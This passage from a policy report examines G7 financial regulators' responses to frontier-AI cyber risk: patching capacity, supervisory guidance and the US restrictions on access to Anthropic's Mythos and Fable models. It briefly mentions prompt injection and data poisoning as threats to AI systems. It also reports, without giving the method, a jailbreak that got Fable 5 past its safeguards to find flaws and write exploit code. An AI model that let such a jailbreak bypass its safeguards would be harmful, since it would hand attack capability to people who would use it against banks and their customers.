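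The group expected attackers to use AI to write personalised phishing messages, imitate real people, and create malicious software that changes to avoid detection. It also mentioned automated exploit development. Attackers might also target AI systems themselves, by corrupting the data a model learns from, extracting confidential information from the model, or feeding it text that makes it misbehave (prompt injection). If many banks relied on the same AI provider, an incident there could affect all of them.

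The statement "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations". Instead, the group suggested seven questions for financial firms:

- Does the way the firm is governed keep up with new AI risks?
- Are its AI systems secure by design?
- Does it check where its data comes from?
- Does it record and review unusual events?
- Can its identity checks withstand AI-assisted impersonation?
- Do its incident plans cover attacks that use AI?
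- How will it get the expertise it needs?

The group advised financial authorities to improve their understanding of AI, encourage firms' leaders to take an interest, talk to technology companies and academics, and include AI in their existing risk management.

The group correctly warned that AI could help attackers "facilitate, accelerate, and broaden" their exploitation of vulnerabilities. But its entry on automated exploits is a single sentence, mostly about searching networks and software faster. The group could not have known how many flaws Mythos Preview would find, or how often it would turn known flaws into working exploits.

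As a result, none of the seven questions covers how quickly a bank could install a large number of urgent patches, or what it would do if a flaw became public before a patch was ready, so a bank could have answered all seven well and still been unprepared for either. The advice to authorities also doesn't cover a private company that knows about thousands of unpatched flaws and decides who may use the model that found them.

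The group went further than the Paris communiqué in one part of its statement, where it encouraged financial authorities to work closely with AI developers. The ministers did not mention AI developers in their passage on cybersecurity.

### What a risk map would contain

The CEG has not published a plan for mapping the cybersecurity risks and opportunities of AI, but it might follow the approach in its quantum roadmap. Under that roadmap, firms list their critical systems, sensitive data and outside suppliers, and then look for gaps in staff and technology. Authorities assess how well prepared the whole sector is.

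The hypothetical payment program that four banks use to send money through the central bank could be one entry on such a map. The entry would record the service at stake, the banks that use the program and the company that makes it. It would estimate how easily an AI model could find flaws in the program, which depends partly on whether outsiders can read the code. It would also say how long the banks need to test a patch and whether they have another way to send payments. Finally, it would list the opportunity for the company to scan its own code with a frontier model before anyone else does.

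With similar entries for cloud services, operating systems and settlement systems, officials could see where a single flaw would stop many firms at once. They could build on the existing lists of important firms that the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response and Recovery* (2025) points to. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, publishes a list of the world's systemically important banks. The EU designates critical technology suppliers, and British law lets the finance ministry do the same.

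These lists name companies but not the software libraries inside their products, so the hardest part of the map to fill in would be the shared open-source code in which Mythos Preview found most of its published flaws. The map would also go out of date quickly as models improved. A detailed version would help attackers choose targets, so the group would have good reason to publish only a summary.

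### How news of a flaw travels

Suppose a researcher in Toronto uses a frontier model to find a serious new flaw in a payment program. The company that makes the program is in Munich and also has customers in Japan and the United States.

The researcher sends the maker a private report with a working demonstration. The maker confirms the flaw and starts writing a patch. It also informs Germany's national cybersecurity agency, the BSI, which can warn its counterparts abroad. At this stage it is best if few people know, because only the maker can fix the flaw.

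Shortly before the patch is ready, the BSI tells BaFin that banks will soon need to update the program urgently. BaFin finds out which German banks use it and wants to warn the supervisors in Tokyo and Washington. Those supervisors need to know the product's name, how serious the flaw is, when the patch will arrive and whether banks can protect themselves in the meantime, but they don't need the exploit. The maker then releases the patch, and the banks start testing it.

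Everyone in this chain has to know how widely they may share a message. Many security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels the sender attaches to it.

| Label | Who may receive the information | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people the sender addresses | The researcher's report with the exploit |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The BSI's early notice to BaFin |
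| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | The maker's advance warning to a company that runs the program for small banks |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public | Signs of an intrusion for banks' security teams to look for |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The patch and the public description of the flaw |

In this example, BaFin can't warn Tokyo or Washington until the BSI agrees, because the notice is marked AMBER+STRICT. The labels are a convention with no legal force of their own, and someone who ignores them mainly risks not getting future warnings.

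Laws can impose stricter limits. Supervisors generally have to keep what they learn about individual banks confidential, and some of what governments know about a flaw may be classified. An intelligence agency may want to keep a flaw secret so that it can use it. The CEG also described a trade-off in its paper on collective response. A larger group is less likely to leave out someone who needs the information, but a smaller one can act faster and keep secrets better.

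A group that meets five times a year can't handle such warnings one by one, but it can arrange in advance how authorities will share them. The same paper recommends up-to-date contact lists, a common vocabulary, standard templates, and a backup in case the usual communication systems fail. It also warns that a single point of contact can become a bottleneck. If BaFin already knew whom to call in Tokyo and had permission to share certain facts, a delay of days could be cut to hours.

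National groups would have to do much of the remaining work. The Japanese working group that first met on 14 May brings together banks, IT companies, the government and the Bank of Japan, according to the Financial Services Agency's *業界団体との意見交換会において金融庁が提起した主な論点* (2026). In the example, it could pass a warning from BaFin to the Japanese banks and the companies that maintain their systems.

All of this works for one flaw, but hundreds in the same month would overwhelm the people involved unless they agreed which to deal with first. Katayama told Jiji Press in the summer that financial firms "need to decide the order of priority for fixing their systems", and she expected the G7 to discuss criteria for this (*Japan's Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards*, 2026). Common criteria would be an obvious subject for a CEG paper on best practices.

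### From a CEG paper to a bank

The CEG can build on existing best practices. Its reconnection framework draws on earlier work by Britain's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group and by American industry bodies, including the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association. A bank in Italy or Japan can therefore benefit from procedures that British and American firms developed.

The AI statement is an example of how the group's papers reach supervisors and firms. Japan's Financial Services Agency published a provisional translation, *「G7 サイバー・エキスパート・グループによる AI 及びサイバーセキュリティに関するステートメント」の仮訳* (2025), in September 2025. The British finance ministry put the G7 Cyber Expert Group statement on its website on 6 October, and the ABA Banking Journal (2025), the magazine of the American Bankers Association, summarised it. A supervisor can ignore such a paper, use it to draw up questions for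 bank inspections, or write parts of it into binding rules.

Supervisors don't have to wait for the CEG. On 22 May, three days after the Paris communiqué, Japan's Financial Services Agency and the Bank of Japan asked financial firms to have their top managers directly supervise preparations for frontier AI. When the Financial Services Agency described the communiqué to the asset management industry on 10 June, it mentioned the general promise to strengthen responses to cyber incidents, but not the CEG's extra work on AI. It discussed frontier AI separately, as part of Japan's own measures. A later CEG paper could still help align such national measures, which matters to banks that operate in several G7 countries.

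### The Cybersecurity Working Group

The G7 also has a Cybersecurity Working Group, which is separate from the CEG. Its members are national cybersecurity agencies, and its work is not limited to finance. In the invented example, the BSI would represent Germany there, while BaFin sits in the CEG. Italy proposed the working group, which first met in Rome in May 2024, according to *The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group* by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. The chair changes with the G7 presidency, so ANSSI took over in January 2026.

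The agencies met in Paris on 27 May, eight days after the finance ministers issued their communiqué. In its declaration, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set four priorities: new encryption to withstand quantum computers, advanced AI, telecommunications, and small and medium-sized businesses. The group wrote that AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities made it more important to write secure software and to prioritise "smart, efficient patching to target the most critical vulnerabilities". This is more practical than the finance ministers' sentence, which does not mention patching. But the agencies set no targets for how quickly to patch, and they did not mention banks or the CEG.

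The declaration also welcomed a paper the group had published in mid-May on listing the components of AI systems. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the parts that make up a program. When someone finds a flaw in a part, users can check the list to see whether they are affected. The paper describes the minimum that such a list should contain for an AI system. ANSSI's *G7* (2026) credits the Italian and German agencies with negotiating it.

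A list like this would help a bank find out whether its AI tools contain a compromised component. It would help much less against an attacker who uses a frontier model to find flaws in ordinary banking software. To defend against such an attacker, the bank needs component lists for all its other programs, so that it knows which ones contain a faulty library.

The working group planned another meeting for the autumn, before handing the chair to the United States. The G7's digital ministers also discussed the security of frontier AI on 20 October, and a new high-level expert group was among the options (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). Another group could add technical knowledge, but it would also make it harder to tell who is responsible for warning banks.

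### No public paper on frontier AI by mid-October

The CEG does not appear to have published anything on frontier AI between the Paris meeting and mid-October. Its newest paper from that period, the *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* (2026), dated 31 July, explains how firms can disconnect from a bank under attack, for example by pausing payments without cutting every link, and what the bank should tell them. This guidance would be useful after any kind of attack, but it does not mention AI in any of the phases it describes.

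At their October meeting in Bangkok, the finance ministers and governors discussed how frontier models affect cyber risk and how to prepare for it together. The French presidency's statement, as quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, does not mention a map or a list of best practices from the CEG.

The group may have finished a map and kept it confidential. Five months is also short by its usual standards. The CEG issued its first statement on quantum computers in September 2024 and took another 16 months to produce the roadmap. That pace was reasonable for a threat experts expected in the 2030s, but frontier AI is developing faster. Anthropic released the successor to Mythos Preview three weeks after the Paris meeting.

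## What defences do financial authorities recommend?

The CEG had no paper on frontier AI, so banks had to rely on guidance from their own authorities. On 15 May 2026, the Bank of England, HM Treasury (the finance ministry) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued a short joint statement that covers most of what other G7 authorities recommend. Hardly any of the measures are new. The authorities mainly want firms to carry them out faster and on more systems at once.

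### The British joint statement

The British authorities want boards to understand frontier AI well enough to decide where to spend money. Some of the most expensive decisions concern old systems. Once a maker stops supporting a program, it normally stops issuing patches, so any flaw that a model finds in the program stays open until the bank replaces it. A security team can point this out but usually can't approve the cost. *Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions in Response to Changes in Threat* (2026), a request from Japan's Financial Services Agency, similarly argues that IT staff can't complete the work alone because it also needs budgets and people that only top executives can provide.

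Firms should also be able to find and fix flaws "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale". To do this, they need an up-to-date list of their machines and the programs on them, or they won't know where a faulty program is running. They scan the machines for flaws, decide which matter most, then test and install the patches. Finally, they scan again to check that the flaws are gone.

The authorities count open-source software among the risks from suppliers, although often nobody is under contract to fix it. Firms should know which outside applications, libraries and services they use, and be ready to fix large numbers of flaws that other people report. A bank can't patch a cloud provider's servers, but it can check how quickly the provider does so and plan for a failure. In the letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026), the ECB's head of banking supervision, reminded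 the chief executives of the banks the ECB directly supervises that they remain "fully accountable" for risks from outsourced technology.

Access control and network separation limit what an intruder can do. If an intruder takes over the web server at the hypothetical bank with the faulty statements page, and that server can connect to every other machine, they can start looking for the payment system. If the bank has divided its network into zones, the server can reach only the database of statements, and a checkpoint blocks its other connections. Access control applies the same idea to people. Employees who answer customers' questions can't change payments, and those who can must confirm their identity with a second device as well as a password. These measures can limit the damage even from a flaw that nobody knows about yet, though they don't remove the flaw itself.

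The British authorities suggest that firms consider automated and AI-enabled defences, which can react as fast as an automated attack. For example, a tool could detect an administrator's account copying thousands of files at 3 a.m. and lock it without waiting for a person. It might also lock out an administrator doing urgent repairs, which is one reason Buch asks for human oversight of such tools. Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), warns in its bulletin *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that firms that don't use AI for defence could fall further behind attackers. In July, however, restrictions still kept euro-area banks from using some of the strongest models, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026).

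Finally, firms should be able to recover quickly. A bank needs copies of its data that an intruder can't change, and staff who have practised restoring them. The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets (the ESAs) add that many recovery plans assume only one system will fail. In *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026), they recommend testing plans against attacks that exploit flaws in several systems at once.

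### A bank with three times as many flaws

The numbers in this example are invented. A bank can test and install 120 fixes a week. In a normal week it learns of 100 new flaws in its systems, 10 of them serious, meaning an attacker could use them to stop an important service. The bank can fix all 100 and has room for 20 more fixes.

Then frontier models triple the number of new flaws to 300 a week, 30 of them serious. The bank now falls behind by 180 flaws a week and has a backlog of 2,160 after 12 weeks. If it fixes flaws in order of arrival, a new one will then wait 18 weeks. Even if the number of new flaws returns to normal, the backlog shrinks by only 20 a week, so clearing it takes 108 weeks, or about two years.

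| What the bank does during the 12 weeks | Fixes per week | Unfixed flaws at the end | Serious ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes flaws in order of arrival | 120 | 2,160 | 216 |
| Fixes serious flaws first | 120 | 2,160 | 0 |
| Doubles its capacity through automation, keeps the order of arrival | 240 | 720 | 72 |
| Doubles its capacity and fixes serious flaws first | 240 | 720 | 0 |

Sorting flaws by severity helps most with the serious ones and costs least. The bank uses 30 of its 120 weekly fixes on them. The backlog is as long as before but, if the sorting is perfect, contains only lesser flaws. If the bank fails to recognise one serious flaw in ten, the backlog will contain about 24 serious flaws after 12 weeks.

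Severity ratings from an AI model may not help much in choosing which flaws to fix first. If Claude rated the bank's flaws as severely as those in Anthropic's public ledger, about 275 of the 300 weekly flaws would look urgent, more than twice as many as the bank can fix. The FSA also warns that attackers increasingly exploit flaws with low scores. It wants banks to judge each flaw by the harm it could do to their own services. For example, a bank should fix a flaw in its payment system before the same flaw in its canteen menu screen.

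If automation raises the bank's capacity to 240 fixes a week, a flaw that arrives 12 weeks into the surge waits three weeks instead of 18, and the bank can clear the backlog in just over five weeks once the flow returns to normal. But the backlog still grows by 60 flaws a week during the surge. To stop that growth, the bank would need to make 300 fixes a week, two and a half times its original capacity.

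Network separation limits how much harm each unfixed flaw can do, though it doesn't change any number in the table. If the bank has 1,000 machines on one open network, an intruder on one of them can try to reach the other 999. If the bank splits them into ten closed zones of 100 machines each, the intruder can try only 99 before having to get past a checkpoint. The checkpoints also run on software that can have flaws, so the bank should patch the checkpoints first.

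A bank would combine all three measures. Sorting is the obvious first step because it needs no new machines and little new software, whereas dividing up an old network can take years. Several authorities recommend a similar order. The FSA tells firms to choose their priority services before any technical work, and Buch lists faster patching as a short-term task and network separation as a structural one.

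### What is binding and what is advice

The British statement creates no new duties. According to a footnote, it "is not intended to introduce new expectations" but brings existing messages together. The law firm Baker McKenzie nevertheless sees it as a clear signal of how the FCA will apply its existing rules (Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026)). Those rules on operational resilience are binding, and a bank that ignored the statement and then had a long outage would find it hard to argue that it was unaware of the risk.

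The other authorities also relied mostly on rules they already had.

| Authority | Document in 2026 | Status | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: OSFI | Bulletin, April | Measures that firms "can consider", linked to existing guidelines | None |
| Britain: Bank of England, FCA and HM Treasury | Joint statement, 15 May | No new expectations; existing rules apply | None |
| Japan: FSA | Request to firms, 22 May | Request that top executives are expected to act on | About one month, as a guideline |
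| Euro area: ECB (Buch) | Letter to the largest banks, 7 July | Supervisor's call for an action plan, based on binding EU law | 31 October |
| EU: ESAs | Statement, 31 July | Examples that add no requirements | None |

The ECB made the firmest request, using a letter to ask each bank for a plan with concrete measures, named responsibilities and a timetable. Its supervisors will monitor progress. The letter is based on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that already requires financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems and oversee suppliers. It covers the largest banks in three G7 countries (France, Germany and Italy), which the ECB supervises directly.

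American federal regulators were less specific. By 29 May they had set no formal expectations on the new threat, according to Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*. In June the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, sent Congress its annual *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). The report describes how AI speeds up attacks, but mostly points to existing rules. For example, banks must have an information security programme and report a serious incident within 36 hours of identifying it. The OCC also recommends "timely patch management" without defining "timely".

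New York State's financial regulator acted sooner. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026), it sent two letters on 21 May to firms subject to the state's binding cybersecurity regulation. One was an advisory on frontier AI, and the other gave broader guidance on periods of heightened threat.

The US Treasury mainly brought people together and offered voluntary tools. In April, it invited banks, technology firms and regulators to a round table on cybersecurity (U.S. Treasury's *READOUT*, 2026). In February, before Mythos, it had published resources on managing AI risks that favoured practical help over prescriptive rules, according to Banking Exchange's *Treasury Rolls Out First AI Advice For Banks*.

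By October, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents for cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Some of these questions concern the risk that a bank's own AI could cause harm without any outside attacker. The OCC (2026) also gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI in everyday business such as lending and payments, but it doesn't offer guidance on patching.

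Politics also affects how far American examiners can press banks. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to formally criticise a bank, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Fewer boards may also have to meet the OCC's minimum standards for overseeing risk. These standards apply mainly to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and in December 2025 the OCC proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion.

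The authorities largely agree on the substance. OSFI writes that frontier AI "accelerates existing risks", and Buch writes that it does not introduce entirely new ones. This view let them act within weeks or months, because they didn't have to write new laws. But a general duty to manage risk doesn't specify how quickly a bank must act, and the British, Canadian, Japanese and EU texts set no maximum time for installing an urgent patch.

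The authorities differ more on suppliers. The FSA tells banks to check whether their maintenance contracts cover patching at night and on public holidays. The ESAs can approach the most important technology suppliers directly, because DORA makes the ESAs their overseers. The ESAs have already asked these suppliers how they manage the new risks, and expect to cover the subject in their 2027 examinations.

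The G7's own work played a small part in this agreement. OSFI lists the CEG's 2025 statement on AI among its related links. The annex to Buch's letter lists international guidelines, including the British joint statement and advice from Canada, Australia and Singapore, but nothing from the CEG. National authorities were evidently reading one another's guidance without waiting for the G7 to issue its own.

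### When the patch causes the outage

Patching faster usually means testing less, which makes outages more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one patch in 500 causes an outage when the bank tests fully, and one in 200 when it shortens its tests. If the bank installs 120 fully tested patches a week, it can expect about three outages in 12 weeks. If it installs 240 a week with shorter tests, it can expect about 14.

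The FSA discusses this trade-off most openly. It suggests that firms consider "reasonably narrowing" their tests, after weighing the risk of a failure against the risk of an attack on an unpatched system, and warns top executives that failures may become more frequent. OSFI also notes that frequent patching can cause outages, and recommends that firms simplify how they approve and test changes. The British authorities ask firms to reduce the risks of faster repairs but don't explain how.

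The ESAs advise banks that automate patching to decide beforehand which patches and systems qualify, run automated tests, and be able to return to the previous version. A bank with 100 identical servers could patch five of them and watch for an hour before continuing or undoing the change, so a faulty patch would affect only those five. This works less well for a payment system that runs on one large machine, and undoing a change is difficult if the new version has already altered the bank's records.

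A bank that can't patch quickly can use what the FSA calls a virtual patch, a filter placed in front of the faulty system to block requests that would exploit the flaw. It is faster to install and easier to remove than a real patch, but it checks only the traffic that passes through it, and attackers may find a variant of the attack that it doesn't block. At the bank with the faulty statements page, an ordinary filter couldn't block requests for statement 1043 from people who don't own it, because those requests look normal. It could still cut off an account that requests hundreds of statements a minute, which would limit the theft.

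The FSA also tells firms to prepare to shut down important services deliberately if the danger becomes too great. The British, Canadian and ECB texts don't mention this option. Taking online banking offline for a night is better than letting an intruder in, but customers who can't see their money may become nervous whatever the reason. A bank would therefore need a clear rule about who decides and an explanation ready for customers, and the FSA asks for both.

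### Too few people to do the work

The FSA considers it unrealistic for firms to expand their IT staff much in the short term. It advises them to concentrate on priority services, especially those reachable from the internet, and to borrow people from other IT projects.

Supervisors' demands can also take time away from fixing flaws. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks, asked the ECB to delay inspections and simulated attacks and to cancel an annual questionnaire on IT risk, arguing that these compete directly for security specialists' time. The ECB postponed the questionnaire's deadline from September 2026 to February 2027 and promised to consider changes to inspections case by case. This seems a sensible compromise, since the questionnaire can wait but an inspection may uncover a weakness that an attacker would use.

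Small firms have the fewest specialists, and 695 of the 961 banks that the OCC supervised in September 2025 had less than $1 billion in assets. The authorities mostly recommend that firms take measures suited to their size. The ESAs reject a "one-size-fits-all approach", and Michelle Bowman, who is in charge of supervision at the Federal Reserve, wants oversight tailored to a bank's size and complexity (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). The AI risk tools that the US Treasury issued in February include guidance that small community banks can scale to their needs, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*.

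Proportionality spares small firms work that only a large bank needs, but it doesn't make them safer. An automated attack on a widely used program can hit banks of any size. If small banks patch more slowly, they will be exposed for longer.

Many small banks leave patching to a supplier, which may not have enough staff when all its customers need help at once. If a supplier serves 60 banks and can install an urgent patch at ten of them a day, the last ten have to wait until the sixth day. The FSA therefore tells firms to confirm that their suppliers could cope with simultaneous demand, and to decide in advance what to do if they couldn't. It also encourages firms to share information and practices through Financials ISAC Japan, an industry group, because no firm can follow all the news about frontier AI by itself.

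### How strong is the evidence for these measures?

In June, Britain's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) advised firms that they may have to cut repair times from weeks to days, and sometimes to hours, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). These times are a target, not a measure of what banks can do.

Even a bank that installed every patch within an hour could fall victim to the earliest attacks, because attackers often strike before the software maker has produced a patch, according to the IMF's patching figures. Fast patching does protect the bank against criminals who copy the method later, but for the first attacks it has to rely on network separation, monitoring and recovery. Buch therefore advises banks to assume that attackers will get through their outer defences.

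Slower attacks are still common. The OCC reports that attackers continue to exploit publicly known flaws and weak login checks at banks and their suppliers. Many known flaws have patches, and installing them and requiring a second login step should stop some of these attacks. In its spring risk report, summarised by Orrick (2026), the OCC judged that banks with such measures and AI monitoring tools would be better placed to limit AI-enabled attacks. That is a reasonable expert judgement, but it isn't a comparison of attacks on banks with and without the measures.

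The British, Canadian, Japanese and EU documents contain no figures on how long banks take to install patches. Some banks appear to have been behind before Mythos. OCC examiners had raised concerns about patching and about systems their makers no longer supported. Buch told euro-area banks to promptly address unresolved weaknesses found in earlier inspections and a 2024 cyber stress test. The ECB plans to compare the action plans that were due in October and share its conclusions with the banks, which could give them a better idea of how they compare with each other.

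The authorities recommend AI scanning but cite no results from any bank, and banks have good reason to keep such results private. The closest public evidence comes from software makers, but the mixed results from Firefox and curl are weak evidence of how well scanning would work on a bank's decades-old payment software. A bank would also need staff to check the scanners' reports while its specialists are already busy with patches.

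The FSA bases its case for basic defences partly on AISI's caveat that its tests did not show whether frontier models could attack well-defended systems. It was fair to conclude in May that firms should keep working on these defences, but the caveat is not evidence that good defences would stop such attacks.

By October supervisors were paying more attention to recovery from successful attacks. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because officials feared serious disruption sooner than they had expected. That month CrowdStrike said that someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code, a widely available programming tool, to hack South Korean banks.

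## Who gets to use the models that find the flaws?

A bank that can run a model like Claude Mythos on its own software has a chance to find a flaw before an attacker does. In April 2026 Anthropic decided which organisations could use Mythos, and all the partners it named were American. In June the US government intervened, and for two weeks no customer anywhere could use the newest version. The other G7 members now had to worry about the US government's decisions as well as Anthropic's.

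### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its limited-access programme Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. JPMorgan was the only bank among them. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, but did not name them.

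Most of the named partners make or maintain widely used software, which was a sensible place to start because one repair can protect all its users. But Glasswing did much less for the programs that banks write for themselves. JPMorgan could search its own code with Mythos Preview, while a German competitor had to use weaker models.

Members could use the model only for defensive work, and Anthropic expected them to share what they learned as far as they could. After using up the free credits, they would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. That is expensive for an AI model, but a large bank could easily afford a search like the one Anthropic ran on OpenBSD, so the obstacle was gaining access to the model.

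On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new members of Project Glasswing in more than 15 countries, including many in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements first, and for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic again did not name the new members, so outsiders can't tell how many were banks.

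### What the other G7 members obtained

Britain's government had early access to Mythos Preview through AISI, which tested the model in April, but British banks had to wait. Several large American banks already had access when sources told Reuters that Anthropic planned to offer it to European and British banks soon, in a report carried by Cyprus Mail (2026) on 26 April. On 19 May, the day of the Paris communiqué, Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reported little change.

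Japan sought access to Mythos through the US Treasury. Its three largest banks met Bessent in Tokyo on 12 May, and the American side signalled that it would consider their request favourably, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. The banks declined to comment for Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026), and it isn't publicly clear whether they received the model as quickly as Bessent had promised Katayama. The episode shows that the Treasury had a say in who could use Mythos a month before the government imposed formal controls.

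EU institutions had a harder time getting access. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP reported that OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model. At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, which would make it the first EU body with access to Mythos (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). An unnamed source told Agence Europe that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA could use the model securely.

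ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, by then, which ENISA did not receive. ENISA's access helps EU officials understand the threat, but it doesn't let a bank in Frankfurt scan its own payment software.

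British and Canadian banks do not appear to have announced any access to Mythos. Some may have it and prefer not to say so, since announcing it would invite questions about what Mythos found in their systems.

### What did the US government order on 12 June?

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of Glasswing partners. Anyone could use Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with added safeguards, including filters that block hacking requests. Neither model was available three days later.

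Published accounts of the government's order differ. Bitter (2026) writes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the government ordered Anthropic to suspend the two models. Reuters reported that President Trump had told the company to block foreign nationals. The law firm Mayer Brown describes a licence requirement.

Mayer Brown's description is closest to the text. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting the models, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). He said that letting a foreign national use a model counts as an export, even inside the United States, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He relied on a definition of a foreign person that excludes lawful residents of the United States, as the Harvard Law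 Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, but includes foreign companies.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), released that evening, described an order to suspend access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The two versions are compatible. Anthropic had no licence when the requirement took effect, so it had to cut off foreign users at once. It also cut off Americans, which the government had not ordered, because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

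The order also didn't cover older models. Techzine reported that some Glasswing members could still use Mythos Preview, so the best-placed defenders lost the newest tool but kept some of their capability.

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. With the jailbreak, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code demonstrating an exploit. If users could reliably get past the safeguards, a model available to everyone would be almost as dangerous as Mythos 5.

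Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak came anywhere near this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. That is good evidence against singling out Fable 5, though it comes from the company with the most to gain from it. The administration's complaint was partly that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

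The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied partly on a rule against helping the military intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it far more widely, including to banks in Canada and ministries in France. The Commerce Department had previously advised that using software remotely over the internet was not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out. Fable's users send it questions remotely and get answers, but never receive the model itself.

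In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick on 18 June what evidence and criteria the department had used. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued five days later. In July the official in charge of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision beforehand and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The precedent mattered more to the allies than the jailbreak because, if the department's reading of the law is right, one letter can cut off every foreign user of an American model overnight.

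### The trusted partners scheme

The leaders' summit at Evian began on Monday 15 June, three days after the order. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries talked with American officials, mainly Lutnick, about a way around the restrictions in which the United States would let chosen "trusted partners" use advanced American models. Rose, Rinke and Payne, in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*, attribute this account to three diplomatic sources and credit the Financial Times with the first report.

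None of these accounts credits the idea to a single government. French President Emmanuel Macron led the talks on it two days later, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* calls the plan a compromise, neither purely French nor a ready-made American concession. At Evian, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also proposed a US-led alliance, but its purpose was to set AI rules, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Some later accounts treat the two proposals as one.

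The partners could be countries or companies. If Japan qualified as a country, a small regional bank might get access along with Japan's three largest banks. If each company had to qualify separately, the largest banks would probably get access first and the regional bank might never apply. Approving companies individually would give Washington much tighter control, but somebody would have to check thousands of applicants.

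Macron said on 17 June that he expected progress on wider access in the coming weeks. According to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, he argued that wider access was in America's own interest, because nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. A White House official said only that the president's team had an open line of communication with allies and was still dealing with its security concerns about Anthropic's model.

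Macron was partly right, since the government lifted the controls within two weeks. But the G7 has not published an agreement, a list of partners or any criteria for choosing them, and the scheme appears to have gone no further than talks. In July the European Commission was still planning what the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls "structured mechanisms" for secure access to advanced AI. ENISA got Mythos 5 after months of negotiation with Anthropic. Lifting the controls probably also made the scheme much less urgent.

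### How access returned, and where it stands

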